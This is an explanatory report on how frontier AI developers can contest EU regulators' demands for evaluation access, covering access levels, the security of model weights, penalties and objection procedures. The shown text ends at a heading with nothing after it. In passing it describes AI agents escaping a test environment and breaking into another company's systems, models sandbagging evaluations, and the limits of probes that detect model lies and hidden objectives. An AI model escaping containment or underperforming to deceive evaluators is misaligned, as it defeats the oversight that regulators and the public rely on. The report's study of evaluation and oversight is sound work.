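# Granting evaluation access while contesting its scope: the duties of frontier AI developers

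## The problem of objecting to a demand for model access

Developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, increasingly let outsiders test those models for dangerous abilities, and in a few places the law can now force them to. Such laws raise the procedural question of what a company must do while it believes a demand for access goes too far.

Suppose a regulator gives a developer two weeks to provide a model with its safety filters switched off, along with the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The developer agrees to the testing and offers to run the unfiltered model on its own servers for the regulator's staff. But it refuses to hand over the weights, because it considers them its most valuable secret and argues that the test does not require them. If the law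 does not specify which side must yield, the outcome depends on who gives way by the deadline.

The case is invented, but European law already allows such a demand. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a decision requesting access must name the technical means, components, conditions and time limit, and the access may extend to source code, weights and everything the developer's own employees can reach. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had already expected that independent testing would need structured access to models and perhaps their weights.

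### What an evaluation is, and who asks for one

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model does. The evaluator sets tasks, records the model's answers or actions, and scores them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from verification, which checks whether someone's claims about a model hold. The forms of evaluation it lists include red-teaming, in which testers attack the model as an adversary would, and human uplift testing, which measures how much the model adds to what a user could already achieve. The regulator in the example wants the filters off because a filter that blocks a question about growing a pathogen also hides whether the model could have answered it, and users sometimes find ways round filters.

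A request for information does not give a regulator access to a model, but it may lead to a demand for access to evaluate it. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office may evaluate a model itself if the information it gathers is insufficient.

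The party seeking access is not always the regulator. The current text of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to test on its behalf. A proposed American federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would have the government license private assessors as independent verification organisations, and Schwab and colleagues found bills in Kenya and Nigeria under which a regulator would accredit AI auditors. Developers also give access to voluntary partners, the best known of which is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no statutory mandate that tests the models companies choose to submit.

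When access depends on the developer's consent, the developer sets the terms. By May 2026 the UK institute had tested Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities from the American developer Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission had by then held four or five meetings with the company, and the Commission's spokesperson still would not speculate about access. Even an investigation after an accident can be narrow. In 2026, autonomous agents belonging to OpenAI, another American developer, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation that followed. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance.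 They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could strike any non-public information from their report. A company that can decline or bargain has no use for a legal objection, so the procedure for objecting starts to matter only when the other side has an order for access.

### What the developer may be objecting to

"The demand goes too far" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

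A developer may argue that the regulator has no power to demand access. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows an evaluation either to assess a developer's compliance when the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The developer might reply that its earlier answers were sufficient, or that its product is not a general-purpose model at all. This is the only objection that, if correct, would logically justify withholding all access.

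The developer in the example objects more narrowly to the scope of the demand, meaning which model and components it covers and for what purpose. The developer agrees to the test but disputes access to the model's weights. An objection to scope usually applies to only part of the demand, so work on the undisputed part can begin.

Complaints about conditions concern the method, timing and security of access. They can overlap with complaints about scope. The European Commission's regulation lists access to the weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model as separate items, but the list does not require a copy of the weights to leave the developer's premises. A developer that refuses to send a file might therefore accept an evaluator who works with the weights on site, which would turn the dispute over scope into one about where access happens. Disputes over other conditions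 are harder to settle. The same regulation lets the Commission require a developer to switch off logging that could track the Commission's own activity, so far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. A regulator has good reason not to want the company watching its tests, but the company has an equally good reason to keep the logs, because it relies on them to detect theft.

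Last, the developer may object to the evaluator, for example because the expert has ties to a competitor or poor security. The European rules let a developer submit reasoned observations about an appointed expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if these prove "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert lacks the required qualities. The remedy is to appoint a different expert, and the evaluation still goes ahead.

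A rule that suspended the whole order over a complaint about one expert would therefore give the developer far more than the complaint justifies. Objections are not always easy to sort, however, and vague law makes sorting them harder. Schwab and colleagues found that most provisions on evaluation name a type of test but do not state the benchmark, the threshold or what counts as failure. If nobody has said what a model must do to pass, neither side can easily show whether the weights are necessary.

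### Three rules for the time before a ruling

A neutral body, normally a court, will eventually decide who was right about access to the weights. Lawmakers have to choose what happens in the weeks or years before that decision.

Under a contest-first rule, the regulator cannot enforce the demand until a court or other neutral body has heard the objection. The developer in the example could let day fourteen pass without a penalty. The regulator would have to seek a ruling, or wait for one, and would meanwhile have only what the developer chose to offer.

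Under a comply-then-contest duty, the developer must give the demanded access by the deadline, even if that includes the model's weights. A court hears its challenge afterwards or at the same time. The developer can still object, but its objection is not a reason to withhold access. If it refuses, it risks a fine while its case is still pending.

The third possibility is partial access while the dispute is decided. The developer provides the unfiltered model on day fourteen and withholds the weights until a judge or another neutral person has ruled on them, preferably quickly. This is often the obvious compromise for a scope objection, but it only works if the disputed part can be cleanly separated from the rest. It also gives a developer with something to hide a reason to dispute the component that would reveal it. And an evaluator that has tested only part of what it asked for may report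 that it found no danger when the danger lies in the part it didn't test.

### The two errors

Each rule accepts some risk of one mistake in order to reduce the risk of another.

One mistake is to delay a lawful test while the model is in use. If the regulator was entitled to the weights and the dispute lasts a year, people use the model for that year without the test having been done. This will usually do little harm, because most tests presumably do not uncover a catastrophe. Occasionally it could do a great deal, and nobody can tell in advance which case they are in without the test. The harm depends heavily on whether the model is on the market. A developer that withholds a model from release until the court rules can take its time contesting the demand without exposing the public to the model, although a model that only the company's own staff use can still do damage, as the break-in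 at Hugging Face showed.

The opposite mistake is to compel an unlawful disclosure that nobody can undo. If the court decides after a year that the regulator had no right to the weights, it can annul the order and tell the regulator to delete its copy, but it cannot make the evaluators forget what they learned or recover a leaked copy. Because whoever obtained the weights could run the model without its filters, the public shares the developer's interest in secrecy, though it also has an interest in testing.

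*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), a paper in favour of wider access, treats a leak as possible but unlikely and counts fewer missed dangers among the benefits of access. The European rules require appointed experts to keep secrets and the Commission to assess their security beforehand. Developers' arguments sometimes wrongly equate giving a secret to an official with a duty of confidence with publishing it. Still, the worry is a real one. When journalists asked the Commission in May 2026 how it would protect a frontier model if it got access, its spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics, The Decoder reports. Keeping the weights in-house does not remove the problem entirely either, because, as Goyal and colleagues point out, people can extract training data and reconstruct features of a model merely by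 sending it queries.

### Suspension, interim relief and irreparable harm

Three legal concepts determine which of these errors a given system tends to make.

A legal challenge has suspensory effect if filing it suspends the order until the court decides. Where this happens automatically, a developer can file just before the deadline for granting access and no longer has to meet it. In practice, this is very close to a contest-first rule. Where suspension is not automatic, the order stays in force and the developer must comply while its case is pending.

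Interim relief softens the comply-then-contest system. It is a quick, provisional court order that suspends or changes the demand until the full judgment, without settling who is right. In many legal systems, the judge asks whether the challenge has some real substance, whether the applicant would suffer irreparable harm without a pause, and whether that harm outweighs the harm the pause would do to others. In the example, a judge could suspend the demand for the weights but leave the demand for the unfiltered model in force. A comply-then-contest system can therefore lead to partial access, decided case by case.

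The case for a pause then depends largely on irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later victory cannot repair. Ordinary costs, such as paying engineers to set up a secure room for the evaluators, rarely qualify because money can compensate the developer afterwards. The standard example of something money cannot restore is a disclosed secret, so the weights are the developer's best ground for a pause and the filters are among its weakest. The developer would still have to explain why disclosure to this evaluator, under these security conditions, would cause the damage, and the regulator could answer by tightening the conditions.

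A developer's ability to protect a secret depends as much on how quickly courts act as on the legal rule. A right to ask for interim relief is of little use if the deadline is two weeks and judges take six. If a judge is available within days, a comply-then-contest duty may protect a secret about as well as a contest-first rule, though the developer has to go to court and make its case. If no judge is available in time, the developer has to disclose the secret before a court rules on its objection.

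### How rare a binding duty is

In most of the world, developers have no demand for model access to object to, because no one has the power to order it. Schwab and colleagues examined the texts of AI rules in twenty jurisdictions up to 30 July 2026. Their sample includes the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil, but not the United States or China, where developers build most of the leading models.

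The survey found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Six are in binding law, and four of those require an evaluation. Two of the four, Article 55(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act on AI, apply to the company that built the model. The other two are an assessment that the AI Office itself performs on certain systems before they reach the market and a Brazilian resolution on auditing the AI that courts use. The Korean provision is best treated as uncertain, because the survey's detailed findings include it but its abstract credits only the European Union with a binding evaluation duty on developers.

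A developer can have a duty to evaluate its models without having a duty to give outsiders access. Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test their own models, while the power to demand access comes from Article 92. Of the 136 provisions in the sample, ninety include self-assessment and thirty allow for an independent third party. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate models, but only the AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Chile, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria had drafted bills with binding duties on developers but had passed none when the survey closed.

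These figures describe legal texts, and practice can be harsher. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A developer under that pressure may find it harder to object than one facing a formal order, because there is no decision for a court to suspend or annul. The European power does produce a decision, with a stated purpose and a deadline. The AI Office's enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models began to apply only on 2 August 2026.

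## How much access an evaluation needs and what it exposes

Whether a demand for a model's weights is excessive is partly a technical question. It depends on what evaluators could find only with the weights and on what the developer could lose by providing them. The European Union's regulation lets the Commission request very deep access, so disputes over scope will often be about how much access the test needs.

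Evaluators usually describe access by how much of the model they can inspect. With black-box access, they send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access gives them a partial view of the calculations in between, and white-box access gives them a full view. Some investigations also need access beyond the model itself, to the source code, the computers that run the model and the developer's staff.

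### What each level reveals and what it risks

The shallowest level is query access through an interface, similar to what paying customers have. Evaluators can put thousands of questions to the model and score its answers, which is enough to find abilities that the model shows readily. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that if evaluators can reach only the commercial product, its safeguards interfere with testing, and query limits may leave them with too few answers for a reliable result.

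Even query access carries some risk for the developer. A dishonest evaluator could collect the model's answers and train a rival model to imitate them, which is known as distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used distillation through OpenAI's customer interface, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The report, published by the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, rates the security risks of different kinds of access. It rates query access among the least risky kinds overall, but gives it a high score for the risk that someone will find ways round the safeguards. The ratings draw on discussions with 39 experts and are only indicative. The report doesn't cover access by regulators and law enforcement, so it applies to a regulator's demand only where the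 technical risk is the same.

A developer can widen query access without showing anyone the model's internals. It can switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers, or supply a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse. It can also reveal the raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. These steps help evaluators tell whether a model cannot do a task or will not do it. The developer keeps the weights, and the main danger comes from the outputs. A malicious evaluator could get the unfiltered model's help with a cyberattack, and even honest testing can leave behind transcripts that describe pathogens or weaknesses in the safeguards.

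Rare behaviour is hard to find with queries alone. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 99% chance of never seeing it, and would need roughly 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. An evaluator who can see these probabilities can multiply those for each successive part of the dangerous answer to calculate how likely it is, without waiting for it to appear. The calculation covers only one wording, so the evaluator still has to know what to look for.

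The same probabilities reveal part of the model's design. In its last step, a model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The scores can vary in only as many independent directions as the list has entries, however large the vocabulary. Someone who collects enough scores can therefore work out the length of the list, which developers often keep secret. This is a real loss for the developer, though the length is only a small part of what someone would need to know to copy the model.

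Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the evaluator chooses. It can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting does not, so it gives a better estimate of what a determined attacker could get from the model. This matters most when customers can fine-tune the model or anyone can download it. The evaluator ends up with a version whose safeguards may no longer work, and knows how to produce it again. Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because an intruder could plant hidden behaviour that affects every later user. That danger is much smaller if the evaluator works on an isolated copy that the developer keeps on its own servers and deletes afterwards.

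White-box access lets evaluators examine a model's internal calculations. A model processes each input in layers, and the intermediate results, called activations, can carry information that doesn't appear in the answer. Gradients show how the output would change if someone slightly altered the numbers inside the model. With both, evaluators can search directly for whatever triggers a hidden behaviour instead of guessing at prompts. But activations and gradients also make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model from outside, and in some cases perhaps its weights.

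An evaluator who receives the weights can do all of this on its own machines, but the developer then depends on the evaluator's security. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. The leak is good evidence against handing out copies, but much weaker evidence against letting evaluators work with weights that stay on the developer's servers.

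None of this establishes that the evaluator is testing the right model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors confirm that the model they test is the one the company has deployed. In the most thorough audits, auditors would also compare the computing power a company has used with the training runs it has declared, since a gap could point to an undisclosed model. Staff interviews could establish whether people followed the written procedures. Several of these authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in wide access, but they concede that audits this thorough would be very difficult today.

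Here the developer exposes much more of its business. Logs may contain customers' conversations, and source code or training methods could help a competitor build a similar model without obtaining the weights. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Hurel and colleagues also warn that access to the hosting infrastructure is the hardest kind to detect and revoke. A regulator would struggle to explain why it needs any of this access to test whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen, but could easily explain the need if it suspected that the company had shown it a different model from the one on sale.

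### A scheme of three levels

There is no agreed standard for how much access an evaluation should get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* offers a common vocabulary of three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and includes everything in the level before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What it allows | What it misses |
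|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries before release, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards, the company's assertions about its own tests | Basic assurance in at least 20 working days | Probably everything except obvious vulnerabilities |
| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, the classifiers' responses | Settings used in deployment, detailed account of the company's test methods | More targeted tests and better estimates, also in at least 20 working days | Behaviour that shows only in the full internals |
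| AL3, white-box | Activations, gradients, unrestricted fine-tuning methods, direct testing of classifiers | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | Probably the most accurate results, in more than 20 working days | Little in principle, but the methods were untried on closed models |

The last entry is a serious limitation. By January 2026, outside evaluators had used white-box methods on models that anyone can download, but had not piloted them on a closed commercial model. The paper considers AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. In practice, access fell well short on time alone. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU's voluntary code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators need more time to use deep access, so a short deadline can make it almost useless.

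The labels also mean different things in different papers. The original scheme does not list a copy of the weights under AL3, and the paper suggests that evaluators could do some white-box work through an interface. Hurel and colleagues use the same three labels but include the weights in AL3 and move the system prompt and the raw chain of thought from AL1 to AL2. A regulator and a developer could therefore agree on "AL2 access" and still disagree about what the developer had to provide. An order that lists the required components avoids this.

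### When shallower access is enough

A developer can reasonably ask why an evaluator needs more than the ability to query the model. The usual answer comes from Casper and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that such black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, their assumptions influence which ones they choose, and they may misread why the model answered as it did. Later experiments support the claim for some questions and weaken it for others.

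Goyal and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise that supports giving evaluators more than interface access. A team with a model's weights and training data discovered that the model had a hidden objective, while a team limited to an interface did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result does not show that the weights were necessary.

Goyal and colleagues separated the factors more carefully in experiments published in November 2026. They tested how an auditor's performance changes with access, data and computing power. The auditor was a small neural network, or probe, trained to answer one audit question. For each of three audit tasks, they varied how many of the model's layers the probe could see, how many queries it could use and how large it was, and ran each combination 64 times.

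The first was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. On 1,650 small models built for the purpose, deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a gap that can range from 0 to 1. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access should help little here, because the gap can be calculated from the model's outputs alone.

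The second task was to detect cheating by a developer. For 1,500 small models, the researchers sometimes replaced the true response to a query with the model's response to another input. They scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the model's final prediction stayed at about 0.5, no matter how many queries it had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer a further 0.06, and the first hidden layer a further 0.05. Even with full access, the average across all probe sizes and numbers of queries was only about 0.7.

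The third task comes closest to a real evaluation. It tested how well probes detected lies by four large language models that anyone can download, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score rose to 0.98. A probe given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. On Mistral, deeper layers kept improving the score, and more transcripts could make up for missing access.

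These scores fell sharply on unfamiliar kinds of lie. The probes were trained on models instructed to deceive, and with full access and the most data they scored 0.99 on such lies. On other kinds they averaged 0.67, and on one kind, deeper access lowered their scores. A regulator with a model's activations may therefore still lack a detector that works on the deception it is worried about.

The study is a limited guide to frontier models because two of its three tasks used tiny models, the third used benchmark data, and none tested access to the weights or training data themselves. Its scores are also only a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, since better methods may exist. Still, the lie-detection results weaken one argument for handing over weights. Most of the benefit came from a single layer of activations, which a developer could compute on its own machines and send to the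 evaluator. The evaluator would have to trust that the activations were genuine, and the cheating experiment suggests it may need a way to check.

Shallower access is therefore enough when the question concerns the outputs themselves and the evaluator can make plenty of queries. It is also enough when those queries have already revealed a dangerous capability. If the unfiltered model gives working instructions for a serious attack, the evaluator doesn't need its activations to confirm that it can. A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) or the company may have supplied the wrong version. A developer can reasonably object if the regulator wants the weights only to repeat a test that can be done with queries, but the objection is much weaker if the regulator is investigating concealment.

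### Deep access without a copy

An evaluator that needs access to a model's internals may still not need its own copy of the model. In the simplest arrangement, an extended interface, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets evaluators request activations, run approved analysis tools or fine-tune an isolated version. However, evaluators can do only what the interface supports, and the developer may see which tests they run.

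Evaluators can instead work on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving them monitored company devices, or showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team under a strict confidentiality agreement. Merging companies already use a similar arrangement called "clean teams", whose members may study a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where they could exploit them. Working on site does not guarantee deep access, as the restricted investigation at OpenAI's offices showed.

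Secure enclaves would protect both the developer and the evaluator. An enclave is a sealed area of a computer's hardware that hides code and data even from whoever operates the machine. The developer could load its model and the evaluator its tests, and neither would see the other's material. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this using software from OpenMined, a group that builds privacy tools, but only on small systems that were not in production. Enclaves and similar tools still need to become more efficient and easier to use before evaluators can rely on them for frontier models, so a developer that offers an enclave today should have to show that the enclave can run the test in question.

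Securing the people who carry out an evaluation matters as much as securing the machines they use. Hurel and colleagues recommend security screening for evaluators' staff, hardware security keys, and passwords that expire automatically when the work ends. They also recommend that evaluators agree by contract to protect the developer's intellectual property and destroy its data. These controls are designed for evaluations that both sides have agreed to. A regulator acting under an order may have no contract with the developer, so the law or the order must impose equivalent duties.

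These safeguards do not settle the dispute over logging. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators' sessions logged and reviewed, and their query patterns checked. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company cannot observe, because a company that knows the questions can train its next model to pass the test. An independent custodian could keep the logs and open them only if something goes missing, though the developer would then take longer to learn of a theft.

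## The European Union's power to demand access to a model

In the European Union, a regulator can end this kind of bargaining with an order under Article 92 of the AI Act, and Article 101 sets the fine for disobeying it. The Commission adopted a regulation setting out the details in July 2026. It entered into force on 10 August, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), part of an online edition of the law run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI.

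EU lawmakers had amended the AI Act the same July through the Digital Omnibus. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no amendments between Article 77 and Article 95, so the rules on access to models did not change. The Omnibus did give the AI Office new powers over AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models, and these powers are more explicit than the ones over models.

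### How a demand comes about

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers only when these are not enough. The Commission can then request documents under Article 91, as it first did in August 2026. Such a request can cover the documentation that developers must already keep and any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024).

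The developer's room to dispute an evaluation depends on the ground the Commission chooses for it. A compliance check is allowed only if the information gathered under Article 91 was insufficient, while an investigation of systemic risk has no such condition. The Act mentions an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts as a typical trigger for such an investigation, but the Office can act without one. The Commission therefore has good reason to rely on systemic risk whenever the model is classified as posing it. In either case, the Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, but does not need its consent.

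Some developers may also have a defence based on timing. PPC Land (2026), a news site on digital marketing, reports that the enforcement powers start only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

Before it requests access, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue about the developer's internal tests, safeguards and procedures. This is the developer's easiest chance to change the demand. In the running example, the developer could press for testing on its own servers. But the dialogue is optional, and Article 92 does not require the Office to accept a reasonable offer or explain why it rejected one.

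The European Commission demands access by issuing a decision. Article 92, in the Commission's current text, requires the request to state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the period for providing access and the possible fines. The regulation also requires the decision to name the components and conditions, so a request for "full access" would be open to challenge. If a developer goes to court, the stated reasons will be most of its evidence of why the Commission thought it needed the weights.

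Neither text sets a minimum period for granting access. When the Commission sets a time limit, it must consider all the interests concerned, including the developer's chance to be heard and the need to move the investigation along. It could set a two-week deadline, or perhaps a shorter one in an urgent case.

### What the developer has to open

The European Commission's regulation allows access beyond employee level. Evaluators may also need to inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with the model. The decision can set minimum requirements for performance, response time and the number of queries the model can handle. The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. For example, an interface so slow that evaluators ran out of time would not comply.

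The regulation does not expressly mention a version without safety filters. The Commission could reasonably argue that a filter that blocks the test questions is a constraint of this kind, and that it may demand the same access as employees who can use an unfiltered version. The case is harder if no such version exists, because the developer could then argue that a duty to give access to a model does not include a duty to train a new one.

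Disputes over scope are likely to be about the words "appropriate" and "necessary". The access that the Commission requests must be "appropriate" to the objectives of the evaluation, which gives the Commission wide discretion. Another paragraph requires the developer to give access to all the elements "necessary" to achieve the purposes in Article 92, and the developer can argue that weights are not necessary if queries and activations would answer the question. The Commission decides this first, and only a court can overrule it.

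The power over logging is also limited to what the evaluation requires. The Commission could require an independent custodian for the logs in the conditions of its decision, but the regulation does not oblige it to.

The Commission normally chooses independent experts through a public call, which it can also use to build a standing list. It may instead appoint members of the scientific panel directly or buy expertise under the EU's procurement rules. When it assesses experts' independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, earlier appointments, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. It only has to take these ties into account, so a contract with a competitor eight months earlier does not automatically exclude an expert.

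### The consultation and the final text

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April. PPC Land and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* quote or summarise enough of the draft to show what changed.

| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Final text of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of access | "In a timely and effective manner" | Without undue delay and within the time limit in the decision |
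| Logging | Developer may have to disable and remove it | Developer may have to disable it |
| Employee-level access | One item in the list of possible access | Possible, and expressly not the upper limit |
| Choice of experts | Open and transparent selection procedure | Public call, with the option of a standing list |
| Reply before a fine | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

The extra week helps a developer already facing a fine. The change on logging presumably lets the developer switch its monitoring back on after the evaluation without rebuilding it. But the access duty itself became stricter, because it now sets a date instead of requiring timely access, so a developer can no longer argue about when access is due.

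PPC Land reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that developers had no way to contest the terms of access before they had to comply. The association cited Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects access to a court. It also wanted to replace employee-level access, which varies between companies, with access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The final regulation kept employee-level access and did not add a procedure for contesting the terms beforehand.

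Larger industry groups also asked for changes. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, said the draft would benefit from "significant improvements", and BSA (2026), a software industry group, stressed legal certainty and proportionality. *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS, advised early preparation because the draft combined broad access powers with tight limits on the defence. By contrast, the Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) welcomed the draft as well structured.

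Uuk (2026) supported the broad access powers in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. He argued that naming the weights and infrastructure would prevent long legal battles, and that a developer able to watch the tests could adapt its model to them. His main evidence for deep access was an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had warned that its set-up could not reliably detect a model that underperformed on purpose. This warning supports giving evaluators access to a model's reasoning, as Uuk says, but it is weaker evidence that they need the weights.

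Uuk also thought the draft did too little. He wanted it to say that the Commission could test versions with and without safety mitigations, and to provide for longer evaluations of riskier models. The final text does neither. He had more success with conflicts of interest. Unlike the draft, the final regulation requires experts to declare their interests, though it omits the 12-month ban he proposed on working for developers afterwards.

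### What refusal can cost

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A developer that refuses because its lawyers sincerely believe the demand is unlawful is still refusing intentionally, so if they are wrong, its good faith can at most reduce the fine.

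A single fine may not persuade a very rich company to open its model quickly. Regulators often speed up compliance with periodic penalty payments, which grow with every day of refusal. It is doubtful whether the Commission can impose them here. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" once, in a sentence about calculating the amount, but the clause that creates the power to punish mentions only fines. The July regulation also mentions periodic penalties, in its time limits for imposing and collecting them. Uuk pointed out during the consultation that neither text set out grounds, a procedure or a maximum, and the final version did not add them.

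The Commission could argue that Article 101's reference to periodic penalties would be pointless if it had no power to impose them. That is a weak basis for a penalty, because EU courts require a clear legal basis for sanctions, and the Commission cannot create a sanction for itself in an implementing regulation. The Digital Omnibus further weakens the argument. For AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, it expressly allows periodic penalties, lists the duties they can enforce and caps them at 5% of average daily income or turnover per day. Lawmakers did not add such a power for models, though they evidently knew how to write one. The better view is that the Commission cannot impose daily penalties on a developer for withholding a model under Article 92.

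Article 92 also does not let officials enter a building and take the weights. The Omnibus does provide for inspections under its rules for AI systems, with help from the police if necessary. A company that builds both a model and a chatbot on top of it could therefore face pressure under those rules, but any demand would have to concern the chatbot's compliance with the Act. If the Commission used the rules merely to get access to the model, the company could argue that the Commission had misused its powers.

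The Commission has stronger ways to pressure a developer than the fine. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine one that ignores the request. The July regulation also allows emergency measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can use these only if the matter is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage, and the developer appears to have infringed the Act. A refusal to give access might count as the infringement, but the Commission would still have to show the risk of serious damage, possibly without the evaluation meant to detect it.

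### Objecting to the Commission

Apart from the dialogue, a developer may have a right to comment before the Commission adopts its decision. Article 94 gives developers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of an older law on product checks, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*. Under Article 18, an authority must give a company at least ten working days to comment before taking a measure, decision or order. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act at once, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its action. It must also tell the company what remedies are available and the deadlines for using them.

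It is uncertain whether this hearing covers a decision requesting access. The wording favours the developer, since Article 18 applies to "any" decision and Article 94 makes no exception for evaluations. A hearing would defeat a surprise inspection by giving notice of it, but a demand for access already gives the developer notice and a deadline. Under the EU Charter, people also have a right to be heard before the authorities take an individual measure that would affect them adversely.

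The Commission can reply that Article 18 applies only with the adjustments that a different setting requires. Recital 164, the explanatory note to Article 94 in Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024), describes these rights as a safeguard for use where needed. The Commission could argue that no safeguard is needed when it is only gathering evidence, because the developer will be heard before any fine, much as companies are in competition cases. The July regulation sets detailed rules for that later hearing and does not provide for one before an access decision. This is weak evidence for the Commission's position, however, because its regulation cannot remove a right that the Act grants.

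The hearing requirement probably applies, and a cautious Commission would offer the ten working days rather than put its decision at risk. But the hearing is of limited use to the developer, because the Commission itself, rather than a neutral body, hears the objection and can adopt the same decision afterwards.

After receiving the decision, the developer can ask for more time, but it must do so, with reasons, before the deadline expires. Asking does not suspend the deadline. The Commission considers whether an extension would harm the investigation. A developer has a good chance of getting another week to build a secure room, but presumably almost no chance of getting an extension to wait for a court's judgment.

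The developer's observations about an expert must concern the qualities that Article 92 requires, which include expertise and independence. The Commission may also end an appointment because of poor security, so a developer would be wise to raise that too, although it is not one of those qualities. The regulation's clause on ending an appointment cites the wrong paragraph for these observations, but a court would probably overlook the error. Observations do not suspend the evaluation, and the regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to answer them.

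A developer has a more limited chance to influence access when it must stream information through an interface. The Commission sets the method and duration, but it may first invite the developer to propose another method. The developer could then offer activations from its own servers instead of a copy of the weights.

### Going to court

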